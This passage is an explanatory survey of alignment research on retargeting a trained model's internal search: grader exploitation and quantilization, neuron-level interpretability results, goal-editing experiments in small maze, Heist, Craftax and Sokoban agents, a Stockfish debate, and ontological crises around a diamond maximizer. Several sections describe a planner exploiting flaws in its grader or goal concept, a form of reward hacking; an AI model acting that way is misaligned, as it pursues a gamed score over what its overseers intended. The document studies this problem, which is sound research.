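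He illustrates this with a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She could make the boy want to do whatever she would *evaluate* as hard work. At first he works hard, but as he gets cleverer, he studies his mental model of his mother and finds that if he scribbles certain signs on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Alternatively, she could make him care about hard work itself, and then he would have no reason to scribble the signs.

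Turner doesn't expect better graders to solve the problem. He imagines enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so some long plan would impair them all and make them write down a huge number. One reader suggested that the graders spend the first 4,999 years improving themselves and refuse to look at any plan they couldn't grade safely. Turner replied that anything short of a perfectly robust mathematical function would still get hacked. Another reader proposed using many different graders and preferring plans they agree on, but suspected that a superintelligence would get around this too.

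Turner's argument applies to retargeting if the planner uses the new concept as a grader. Suppose people make a planner search for the plan that most strongly activates "living human" in its prediction of the future. The planner is then in the position of the first boy, and it can exploit any flaw in the concept. This is true even though the concept is inside the planner, because the argument doesn't depend on anyone physically tampering with the grader.

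Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that a system which picks the best plan it can find would outcompete one that doesn't. He added that ruling out some plans still leaves a search for the best of the rest. Turner thinks this misdescribes how thinking works. He usually considers at most three plans and spends most of his effort coming up with them. He also expects a smart agent that cares about diamonds to avoid thoughts likely to deceive it about diamonds, because being deceived would get it fewer. Wei Dai answered that people regularly talk themselves into crazy ideologies, often without anyone trying to trick them. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and might hit on dangerous ideas as often.

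They agree that an exhaustive search would exploit a flawed concept, but disagree about how often a more selective thinker would run into its flaws. In the example above, where one plan in a billion is bad, an agent that considers three plans for each of a million decisions has a 0.3% chance of considering a bad one. If one plan in a million is bad, the chance rises to 95%. Nobody has measured the rate for a real concept in a real model, and Wei Dai's examples suggest that the rate isn't very small for humans.

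Some commenters looked for a middle way. One compared two ways of getting GPT-3, an early language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or part of a word). They expected the model to produce a reasonable essay if it wrote normally, and a search for the highest-scoring text to produce something like "good good good" for 600 tokens. Another commenter connected this idea with quantilization. A quantilizer takes an ordinary source of plans, such as an imitation of a person, and picks at random from the fraction q of its proposals that the target scores highest. If the source proposes disastrous plans with probability p, the quantilizer picks one with probability at most p/q, however wrongly the target scores them. If p is one in a billion and q is 1%, the risk is at most one in ten million.

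In exchange, the quantilizer's plans are only about as good as the best of a hundred ordinary ones. The commenter called it a dial for trading capability against safety, and pointed out that somebody still has to supply the source of ordinary plans. For retargeting, the planner's own way of proposing plans might serve as that source, but the planner learned it while pursuing its old goal.

Another reader asked Turner how a mother would make her child care about hard work directly. He admitted he didn't know how to do it perfectly, but suggested praise, sweets and films with hard-working heroes, or some kind of "model surgery" that transplants values from people who already have them. His later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", and argues that training could give an agent good values without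 it. But a child who learns to love long hours instead of hard work has the wrong value, even if he never tries to fool anyone. Retargeting runs the same risk if people can't tell the model's concepts apart.

### How much of the vocabulary people can read

The natural place to look for a network's concepts is its neurons, the units that each compute one number from a weighted sum of their inputs. For years many researchers considered neurons unsuitable because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the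 neurons' activations into units that each respond to fewer unrelated things.

Wentworth gave a different diagnosis in his 2023 plan. He argued that researchers who treat neurons, directions in the activations, or simple components of the weights as the units of meaning have each picked a structure that is easy to measure. He thinks people see units with a jumble of meanings when they pick badly. "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", he writes. Someone who describes a network as a decision tree may need an enormous tree and wrongly conclude that the network itself is hopelessly complex. The wrong units make every description take more bits. They also make editing unreliable, because a component that seems to hold one concept does other jobs too.

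In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons had been good units all along. He had helped make the case for superposition, but he now attributes the confusion in InceptionV1 mostly to design flaws and weak tools. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Using better tools, he estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

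Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation still counts. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. He finds these offshoots reassuring because they are related to the main job, and for someone reading the network they are. But a related offshoot can be as bad as an arbitrary one for someone setting a goal, just as a plucked chicken fits the description "featherless biped" without being human.

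*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a short description captures a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on strong activations. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test, because a description that separates passages about people from random text may not separate them from passages about chimpanzees.

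Tigges and colleagues' agents also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. The paper reasonably counts this as a success for the descriptions, since the agents worked from them and the neurons responded. It also shows that a deliberate search soon goes beyond the range of activations anyone has observed. A planner would work from the activation instead of the description, and the experiment doesn't rule out that it would find strong activations that the description doesn't fit.

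Understanding a neuron requires knowing both what makes it fire and what it contributes to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The standard automated description, based on when the neuron fires, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what neurons contribute, using the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words. It was introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

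They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of the network, which would let people use one dictionary for the whole model. But facts are spread across neurons, so they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons stood for something related to the fact. If "human" is spread out in the same way, no single 20-bit name will identify it, and people will have to find the whole group of neurons.

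Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as those from sparse autoencoders, so researchers can trace a model's computations without first training a second network. But such a trace must include many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear name, a description of what a large model is doing at one moment can be very long.

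In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that this research was originally meant to predict what models do in unfamiliar situations, and worries that the findings depend on which prompts researchers examine. Other critics doubt the overall conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a person can know most of the words in a language and still understand almost nothing of a technical book written in it.

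In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at decomposing networks fully into understandable parts, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Partial knowledge of a network is useful for that kind of monitoring but much less useful for retargeting, because a goal written with a partly understood concept has errors in the part that nobody understands.

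Writing a goal into a model also takes more than being able to read its concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons both to detect harmful text and to steer what a model writes. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered about as well as trained methods. This kind of steering adds a concept to the model's activations, which pushes its output towards a topic. A goal like "biped and not feathered and not chicken" also requires a way to write "and not" so that the planner treats it as a condition on its plans. These logical words take up only 8 of the 68 bits in the written goal, but in a real network someone would first have to find out how the network represents them.

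## Simple test goals in small agents and a chess engine

Researchers have tried to set goals inside small trained agents, such as reaching a particular square of a maze or picking up the green key. These goals are much simpler than "keep at least one human alive". Their meaning is clear, and anyone can watch the agent to see whether it pursues them, so if an edit fails, the vagueness of the goal can't be the reason.

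### A mouse that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through mazes. Another group had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a reward. The reward was a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the maze's top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and ran towards the top right.

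The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them, and a simple formula based on three distances predicted the outcome 82% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even when the paths were the same length. Only the number of steps would matter to a mouse that planned its route, but this one is more likely to go for cheese that is close in a straight line, even if a wall is in the way. The network therefore has at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues, so people can't redirect it by swapping out a single goal.

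About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. In 11 of these channels, the activations peak where the cheese is. To check that the network uses these channels, the researchers overwrote them with values from a different maze. The mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They then set a single activation in one channel to a high value, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

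They tested every square as a target. Suppose the shortest path to a square has t steps, and pᵢ is the probability that the network picks the right move at step i. The square's score is

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

which is an average probability of making the right move. Over all the squares in 13 by 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are probabilities per step, so they are less impressive than they look. A mouse that makes the right move 65% of the time would complete a 20-step path without a mistake about once in 5,500 attempts, although it could turn round and try again.

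The score was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the mouse's starting point in the bottom left to the top right corner, but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. The edit still made the mouse more likely to reach squares at every distance. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

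It is debatable whether these edits changed a goal at all. The researchers also measured how the network's activations differ between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, and subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. In most mazes this had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding the difference did not make the mouse seek the cheese more strongly. One reader argued that the channels only record where the mouse believes the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that changing this belief is part of changing the motivation, because any motivation in a network must be made of mechanical steps. The reader accepted this but doubted that editing beliefs would let people control a smarter agent with complicated plans. The researcher agreed, and added that retargeting the search of a very advanced AI didn't seem practical.

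The reader's distinction matters for Wentworth's proposal. An edited belief can express only goals of the form "go to this square", because the channels hold only positions. The edit also works only as long as the agent doesn't check the belief. The mouse has no memory and never discovers that the belief is false, but a more capable agent would arrive at the square, see no cheese and look elsewhere.

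### Keys in a fixed order

An agent with several goals must also choose between them. The game Heist contains a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem, and in full levels the player needs the keys in that order to unlock the way to the gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that mastered the game. The researcher then put it in a cross-shaped maze with one item in each arm and no locks. The agent could go straight to any item, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

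This network uses the same channels for all four items, at different levels of activation, so the researcher tried adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In one of the later layers, adding 4.8 sent the agent to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The best result in any layer was 75% for the red key and 50% for the gem. The researcher suspects that the red key was harder because the agent always collected it last of the three keys during training.

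These shifts probably work by making the agent's activations resemble those from a different stage of the game. Strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects items. A positive shift therefore resembles a later stage, when the blue key is already gone. The researcher could not tell in advance which shift would lead to which item, and warns that the shifts push the network into states it never reaches in normal play. Setting the activations for some arms of the maze to zero was more targeted and more reliable. The agent then avoided those arms every time, whichever items they contained.

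### Reflexes in a survival game

*Searching for Goals*, a 2025 study inspired by Wentworth's proposal, used the game Craftax because mazes don't require much long-term planning. Craftax resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, in which a player has to survive, fight monsters, and gather wood before making a pickaxe. The agent was a network of about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. Because so many of the game's tasks build on each other, the researcher hoped to find a general planning ability that could serve different goals.

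The researcher first tried to find the agent's current goal in its activations by training linear probes, simple formulas that read information off a network, to predict the agent's next achievement or the next item it would gather. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the state of the game. Anyone who sees the player's surroundings and inventory can usually guess what it will do next, so the probes' accuracy gave no evidence that the network stores a goal. Steering the agent with the directions the probes had learned didn't make it pursue other goals either.

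Editing the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a single new reward, such as for killing cows, making torches or placing stone on lava, and penalised large changes to the weights. They then copied only the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original do as well as the retrained copy. Copying the weights for two goals at once also mostly worked, and the agent then pursued both.

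The researcher concluded that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes and no long-range reasoning that could be redirected. Training it to gather coal may only strengthen habits that already make it pick up coal. Each goal has its own set of weights, and the researcher found no shared place where one could insert an arbitrary goal. Finding the weights for killing cows also requires rewarding the agent for killing cows, which is easy because the game can count the kills. The method can't help with goals that nobody knows how to score, which are the goals for which retargeting is most attractive.

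In 2024 another researcher looked for where a goal might be stored in a much smaller agent, trained in a 4 by 4 grid with three coloured keys and a moving obstacle. The reward alternated between favouring the purple key and favouring the blue one, in phases of about 246,000 steps. At first the agent needed more than one phase to learn either task, but later it could switch between them within a phase and earn more than 90% of the maximum reward on both. Much of what it had learned must therefore have served both tasks. The researcher took this as a sign that the goal might be a separate, replaceable part of the agent, but had not yet located it. The researcher next planned to edit the agent so that it collected a key of a colour it had never been trained to collect, which would be a much stronger test than any of the experiments above.

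### A planner with no place for a new goal

None of these agents clearly searches for plans. The best evidence of search in a small agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning algorithm. For each square, they could read from the network which direction the player would next step onto it from, and which direction the player would next push a box off it. Together these readings formed a plan, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. The plan improved if the network had extra time before its first move.

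They then edited the plan in levels they had built with a short route and a long route, changing the activations so that the network represented the short route as one it would never take. With edits to its last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases when the routes were for the player, and in 80.6% when they were for a box. Random edits of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. So people can choose the agent's route, but the agent still tries to get every box onto a marked square.

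In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm in a similar network. The network starts short path segments at the boxes and the marked squares and extends them one square at a time. When a segment runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes it. If two paths compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The researchers used this understanding to change the search. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and it solved a 40 by 40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

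They consider this a real example of what Hubinger and colleagues worried about, a trained system that pursues a goal by internal search. It has also learned a slightly different goal from the one it was trained on. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step, but the strength of a path's activation doesn't depend on its length. The agent prefers short paths only because short segments meet sooner. This preference is a side effect of how the search works, although people usually think of such preferences as part of the goal. If someone gave this search a new goal, the agent would still prefer short paths.

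*Searching for Goals* calls retargeting the Sokoban network infeasible because of the environment. The game has only one kind of goal, so the network never needed a way to represent others. Researchers might be able to make the network treat an ordinary square as a marked one, much as Mini and colleagues created imaginary cheese. But an algorithm that only connects boxes to marked squares has no obvious way to represent the goal "solve the level with as few pushes as possible". The Sokoban agent does real search but has a fixed goal, whereas the agents whose targets researchers could change showed little sign of search.

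### A chess engine that counts pawns

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, commented under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that strong planners may be hard to retarget even if the new goal is perfectly clear. His example is Stockfish, a chess program that combines a search through possible moves with specialised shortcuts for judging who is winning. If someone wanted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, the goal as stated would be trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. A more interesting version would be to have as many pawns as possible after 40 moves.

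Stockfish can count pawns, and its search could in principle look for any outcome, such as keeping its pawns until move 40. But it can't search that far ahead, so it relies on an evaluation function, which estimates from a position how likely each side is to win. This function may rate a position highly because two sacrificed pawns have opened up the enemy king, even though losing those pawns is bad for the new goal. Endgame tables are even less useful. They list the result with perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, but the program can't use a list of wins and draws to work out how to keep its pawns, so someone would have to compute the whole table again for the new goal.

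The loss can be large because good shortcuts let a search look much further ahead. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead (counting both sides' moves) means examining about 35⁸, or 2 trillion, positions. The standard method, alpha-beta pruning, skips moves that can't affect the result. If it always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only about 2 × 35⁴, or 3 million, positions. If it always tries the worst move first, it skips nothing, and examining 3 million positions gets it only about four moves ahead. An engine that first tries the moves most likely to win would fall somewhere between these extremes if its goal were to keep its pawns instead.

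Xu concluded that an AI may have the concept of human values and still be bad at estimating how its actions will affect them in the long run, so it would lose out to AIs that pursue the goals they were trained for. Wentworth accepted that training favours specialised shortcuts, but argued that narrowly specialised systems won't be the dangerous ones, and that a system that can do almost anything must have learned methods that carry over to new tasks. Xu replied that even general minds are much better at some things than others. Humans could devote their lives to building large cubes of iron, but they are far better at seeking status.

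Another reader thought a moderate loss of skill might be acceptable, because if people could retarget all the relevant AIs, the AIs would pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu expected the gap to be more like the one between an old machine-learning method and modern neural networks than a factor of ten. Nobody in the thread had measured it, and chess may exaggerate the problem. Stockfish has only ever had one goal, whereas a general assistant works on thousands of different tasks, so retargeting the assistant may be more like a person changing jobs.

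### Whether shortcuts depend on the goal

Wentworth had already discussed the same problem with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah argued that an AI can't search through 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, so most of its skill must be in coming up with good plans to consider, and changing the goal of the search wouldn't change that. Wentworth suspected that Shah was picturing a search that tries plans blindly, and pointed to A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route.

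A* always extends the partial route with the lowest value of g + h, where g is the length of the route so far and h, called the heuristic, is an estimate of the remaining distance. Shah answered that A* supports his case, because one would have to change both the goal and the heuristic, and good heuristics are very specific to the goal. Wentworth replied that a program can generate heuristics automatically by dropping some of a problem's rules. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance, which is a useful estimate for any start and finish. On his view, such a heuristic belongs to the environment rather than the goal.

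A small example shows what Shah and Wentworth each get right. Suppose a search starts in the middle of an open 21-by-21 grid, moves up, down, left or right, and has a target ten squares to the right. The heuristic is the distance to the target with walls ignored, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the two squares. Without it, the search examines all 181 squares that are closer to the start than the target is. With it, the search examines only 10. If the heuristic still measures the distance to an old target ten squares to the left, the search examines 290 squares before it reaches the new one. Shah is right that an old heuristic can be worse than none, but, as Wentworth says, replacing it only takes putting the new target's coordinates into the same formula.

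Their disagreement therefore depends on whether a trained network computes its heuristics from the current goal or has them fixed for one goal. Shah asked why training would produce general heuristics in a system that has only ever had one objective, when specific ones would be faster. Wentworth was imagining a system whose search constantly calls itself on new subproblems, so it needs general heuristics to handle its changing subgoals. Shah conceded that this design was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

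They also disagreed about whether an adult human's search could be retargeted. Shah doubted it, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people take on arbitrary jobs and find ways to do them, but he expected the result to be very unlike a normal human. He admitted that most people seldom use this ability and act mostly out of habit.

The Sokoban network is some evidence for both Wentworth's view and Shah's. Its rules for extending a path describe how boxes move, which would be useful for many goals, as Wentworth would expect. But the paths always start from boxes and marked squares, because the only goal in training involved those. The maze mouse fits Shah's picture better, since it still tends to head for the top right, where the cheese was during training.

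General heuristics can also be too weak. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that a planner that scores sequences of five actions by how close they bring it to the final goal can stand still forever, even if its predictions are perfect and it always finds the best-scoring sequence. The proof uses states on the curve (s, s²) with the goal at s = 2. The squared distance to the goal is 18 at s = −1 and 20 at s = 0, so moving along the curve toward the goal at first increases the distance. The paper's remedy is to give the planner nearby targets taken from a recorded route to the goal. A* wouldn't get stuck this way because it keeps searching until it reaches the goal, but planners with limited time often have to stop early. They may need a new route for a new goal, which a straight-line estimate doesn't provide.

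### Agents trained to accept any goal

If training with one goal produces machinery for only that goal, developers could train for all goals from the start. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes agents of this kind, which train without rewards and can later act on a reward function that a user gives them, without further learning or planning.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) sets out how many of them work. The agent learns a list of features φ(s) that describe each state s of its world, and it learns a way of behaving for every reward of the form

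r(s) = φ(s)ᵀz

where z says how much weight each feature gets. When someone supplies a new reward, the agent chooses the z that fits it best, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. If some z fits the reward exactly, and training has fully succeeded, the agent's behaviour is optimal for that reward. If none does, the agent pursues the nearest goal that it can express.

The closest goal that an agent's features can express may be useless. An agent on a 5 by 5 grid might have only a constant, the column and the row as features. It can express "go right" as a reward that increases with the column. But if the reward is 1 on the central square and 0 everywhere else, the best fit gives the column and row no weight, because the centre is in the middle of both. The fitted reward is then 0.04 on every square, so the agent has no reason to move. If the agent also has a feature for squared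 distance from the centre, the best fit is still inexact, but it peaks at the centre and the agent goes there. The machinery for pursuing goals is the same in both cases, and only the added feature makes it possible to set the goal.

According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents based on forward-backward representations can in theory represent any reward, because they don't start from a fixed list of features. They turn a reward into a vector z by averaging r(s)B(s) over all states, where r(s) is the reward in state s and B(s) is a learned description of that state. In practice, z has a limited number of entries. If the world has more states than z has entries, some different rewards must produce the same z, and the agent treats them as the same goal. The agent's training determines which rewards these are, because B is learned.

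An agent given one exact state as its goal can also pursue other states that it represents similarly. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that accepts any state as its goal. When placed near the goal, the agent went to the closest region that looked similar in its own representation, even if there was a shorter path to the goal itself. The researchers then altered one patch of the environment so that the agent represented it like the goal. The agent often made a detour through the patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal.

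### What a simple success shows

The successful edits all used something the network already tracked for its old task, such as the position of the cheese or the items left to collect. They show that people can find and change such a record inside a network, and that the network's behaviour depends on it. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that trained networks are too tangled to steer. The edits are much weaker evidence about goals that the network had no use for in training. Even among simple goals, success depended on how close the new goal was to the old behaviour. The green key was an easier goal to set than the gem, and a square beside the mouse's usual route was easier than one far from it. So these agents are not target-agnostic in the sense that every goal can be set equally well.

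Planning in large language models may depend less on any one goal, because they have learned from text about almost every human pursuit and people give them new tasks all the time. *Searching for Goals* suggests that such models may already have learned goals covering anything people might want them to pursue. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, moving through a grid world, represents both its own location and the goal's. Before it reasons about a move, its activations also contain longer-range plans, and afterwards they mainly represent the next action. Objects that merely looked like goals still biased its behaviour.

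The result is harder to check when the goal is more difficult. Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by comparing pictures of the activations with pictures of the maze, and they knew an edit had worked when the mouse went to the right square. For a goal such as "serve the user's real interests", there is no picture to compare with the activations, and an agent that pursues a close substitute may look successful for a long time. Success with a maze square therefore tests whether people can change a goal once they have found it, but hardly tests whether they can find the right one.

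## Diamonds: a simple goal when the model's concepts change

A maze square stays the same square however much the mouse learns. A more powerful system's goals are less stable, because as it learns, it may come to describe the world in new terms. Researchers call it an ontological crisis when a system's model of the world changes so much that its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

The standard example is an AI that should make as much diamond as possible. This goal involves no human values, and the amount of diamond has a short physical definition, the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, set it as a research problem. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) found the goal hard to write down even if the designers had unlimited computing power.

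### Carbon in a universe without simple atoms

His longer account, *Ontology identification problem*, appeared on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The designers can't simply replace reward with diamonds. They can interpret a program's output, which predicts what the agent's webcam will show, but they have no general way to look inside an arbitrary program and count the diamonds. If they reward the agent for seeing diamonds, it can put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

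Yudkowsky then imagines designers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They let the agent consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, and it represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Its goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. In the real universe, the agent's experiments will soon give results that don't fit, but it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation it can form is that it lives in a simulation run on an enormous computer built from indivisible atoms. It will then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation, and Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious how it would behave.

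This agent acts exactly like one that believes in quarks but considers all universes made of quarks equally good. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that carbon atoms are indivisible, it will choose its actions based only on what they would achieve in that case.

The common-sense response is for the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and go on making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding, and he knew of no formula for it. Even with this change, the old goal leaves some choices open, such as whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and half of it decays to nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Yudkowsky compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are people. Someone used to valuing whole human minds learns that minds have parts, some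 of which chimpanzees share, and then has to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. A wrong answer about chimpanzees would matter far more than one about carbon-14.

The agent could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is also a concept in its model. If the goal defines programmers in terms of indivisible atoms, the agent will have the same trouble finding them as it has finding diamonds.

A commenter on the Arbital page thought the problem arose only because the goal was written by hand. If an agent learned from experience what a programmer is, the same learning process could work out what a programmer is under the new physics. The commenter also thought nobody should write goals directly into an AI's basic physics.

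I think this objection largely succeeds against the indivisible-atoms example, and it also favours a retargeted model, because the model's concept of diamond would be learned. People kept buying diamonds after physicists discovered the neutron in 1932, because nobody recognises a diamond by its neutrons.

 

The greater danger for retargeting is that the model may change how it stores the concept. Yudkowsky expects a system to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics. Suppose people have set a model's search to pursue whatever one group of neurons detects. With further training, the model may come to recognise diamonds with other neurons, and the old group may start to detect something related, such as advertisements for engagement rings. The search would then pursue advertisements, even though the model still had an excellent concept of diamond.

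Yudkowsky suggests describing the concept instead of recording its location. A program could search the model for things that have six smaller parts of one kind and bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and run again whenever the model changes. Its programmers would have to understand the model's format well enough to guess how carbon would appear in it. He also thinks programmers may be able to avoid the problem in practice if they can read the changes as fast as the model makes them.

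### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

Four years before Yudkowsky's account, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had proposed a method that works for very small models. Let U₀ be the goal, which gives a value to every state in the old model. De Blanc looks for a translation φ that turns each state s of the new model into probabilities over the old model's states t. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts:

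U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

To find φ, he also needs a translation back from the old model to the new one. For every action, he translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result there, and translates that result back. If the translations are good, this nearly matches what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same observations. He measures the mismatches as Kullback–Leibler divergences, adds them up, and has a program adjust both translations until the total stops falling.

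In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table below shows the translation from the best of ten runs. The last column applies that translation to a different goal, standing on the third square.

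| Square in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent whose goal was the right end still goes there, as it should. The other goal is now ambiguous. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "second from the right" were the same square, so nobody had a reason to say which they meant. In the new corridor they are squares 3 and 4, and the method sends the agent to square 4. The designers may have wanted that, but the choice was based on how the two corridors fit together, not on any information about what the designers wanted.

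De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and lists several limits. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the agent's sensors and possible actions have to stay the same. The program also produced different translations in different runs, so someone has to pick the best. The method quickly becomes impractical as models grow. A model with just 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so a translation between two such models has about a trillion entries. Both models must also be written out explicitly, which nobody can do for the world model of a large neural network.

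### Concepts only as fine as training required

In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, Arun Jose (2024) applies the same worry to retargeting. He imagines an 18th-century altruist who is considering giving up meat and asks you whether animals have souls. You could explain modern theories of moral status, but the altruist would probably walk away. You could also answer yes or no, and try to address what the altruist wanted to find out. The altruist cares about something real, but their concept of a soul is too crude to single it out.

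Jose thinks an AI's concepts may be crude in the same way, because training makes them only as precise as the task requires. For example, a model trained to sort photographs of jewellery may have a single concept for clear, sparkling stones, which covers diamond, cubic zirconia and cut glass. If people point the model's search at this concept, the model may bring them diamonds for a while, because that is what jewellers sell. When the model learns some chemistry, the concept can develop into "crystal of carbon", "stone that people pay a lot for" or "anything that sparkles like this". The people who set the goal never chose between these, and if the concept becomes the last one, the model can meet the goal most easily with glass.

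Even a perfect human definition of diamond wouldn't help, because retargeting doesn't change the model's concepts. The goal can be only as precise as the model's own concept of diamond. Jose would therefore build the retargeting into every step of training, so that the concept improves as the model does.

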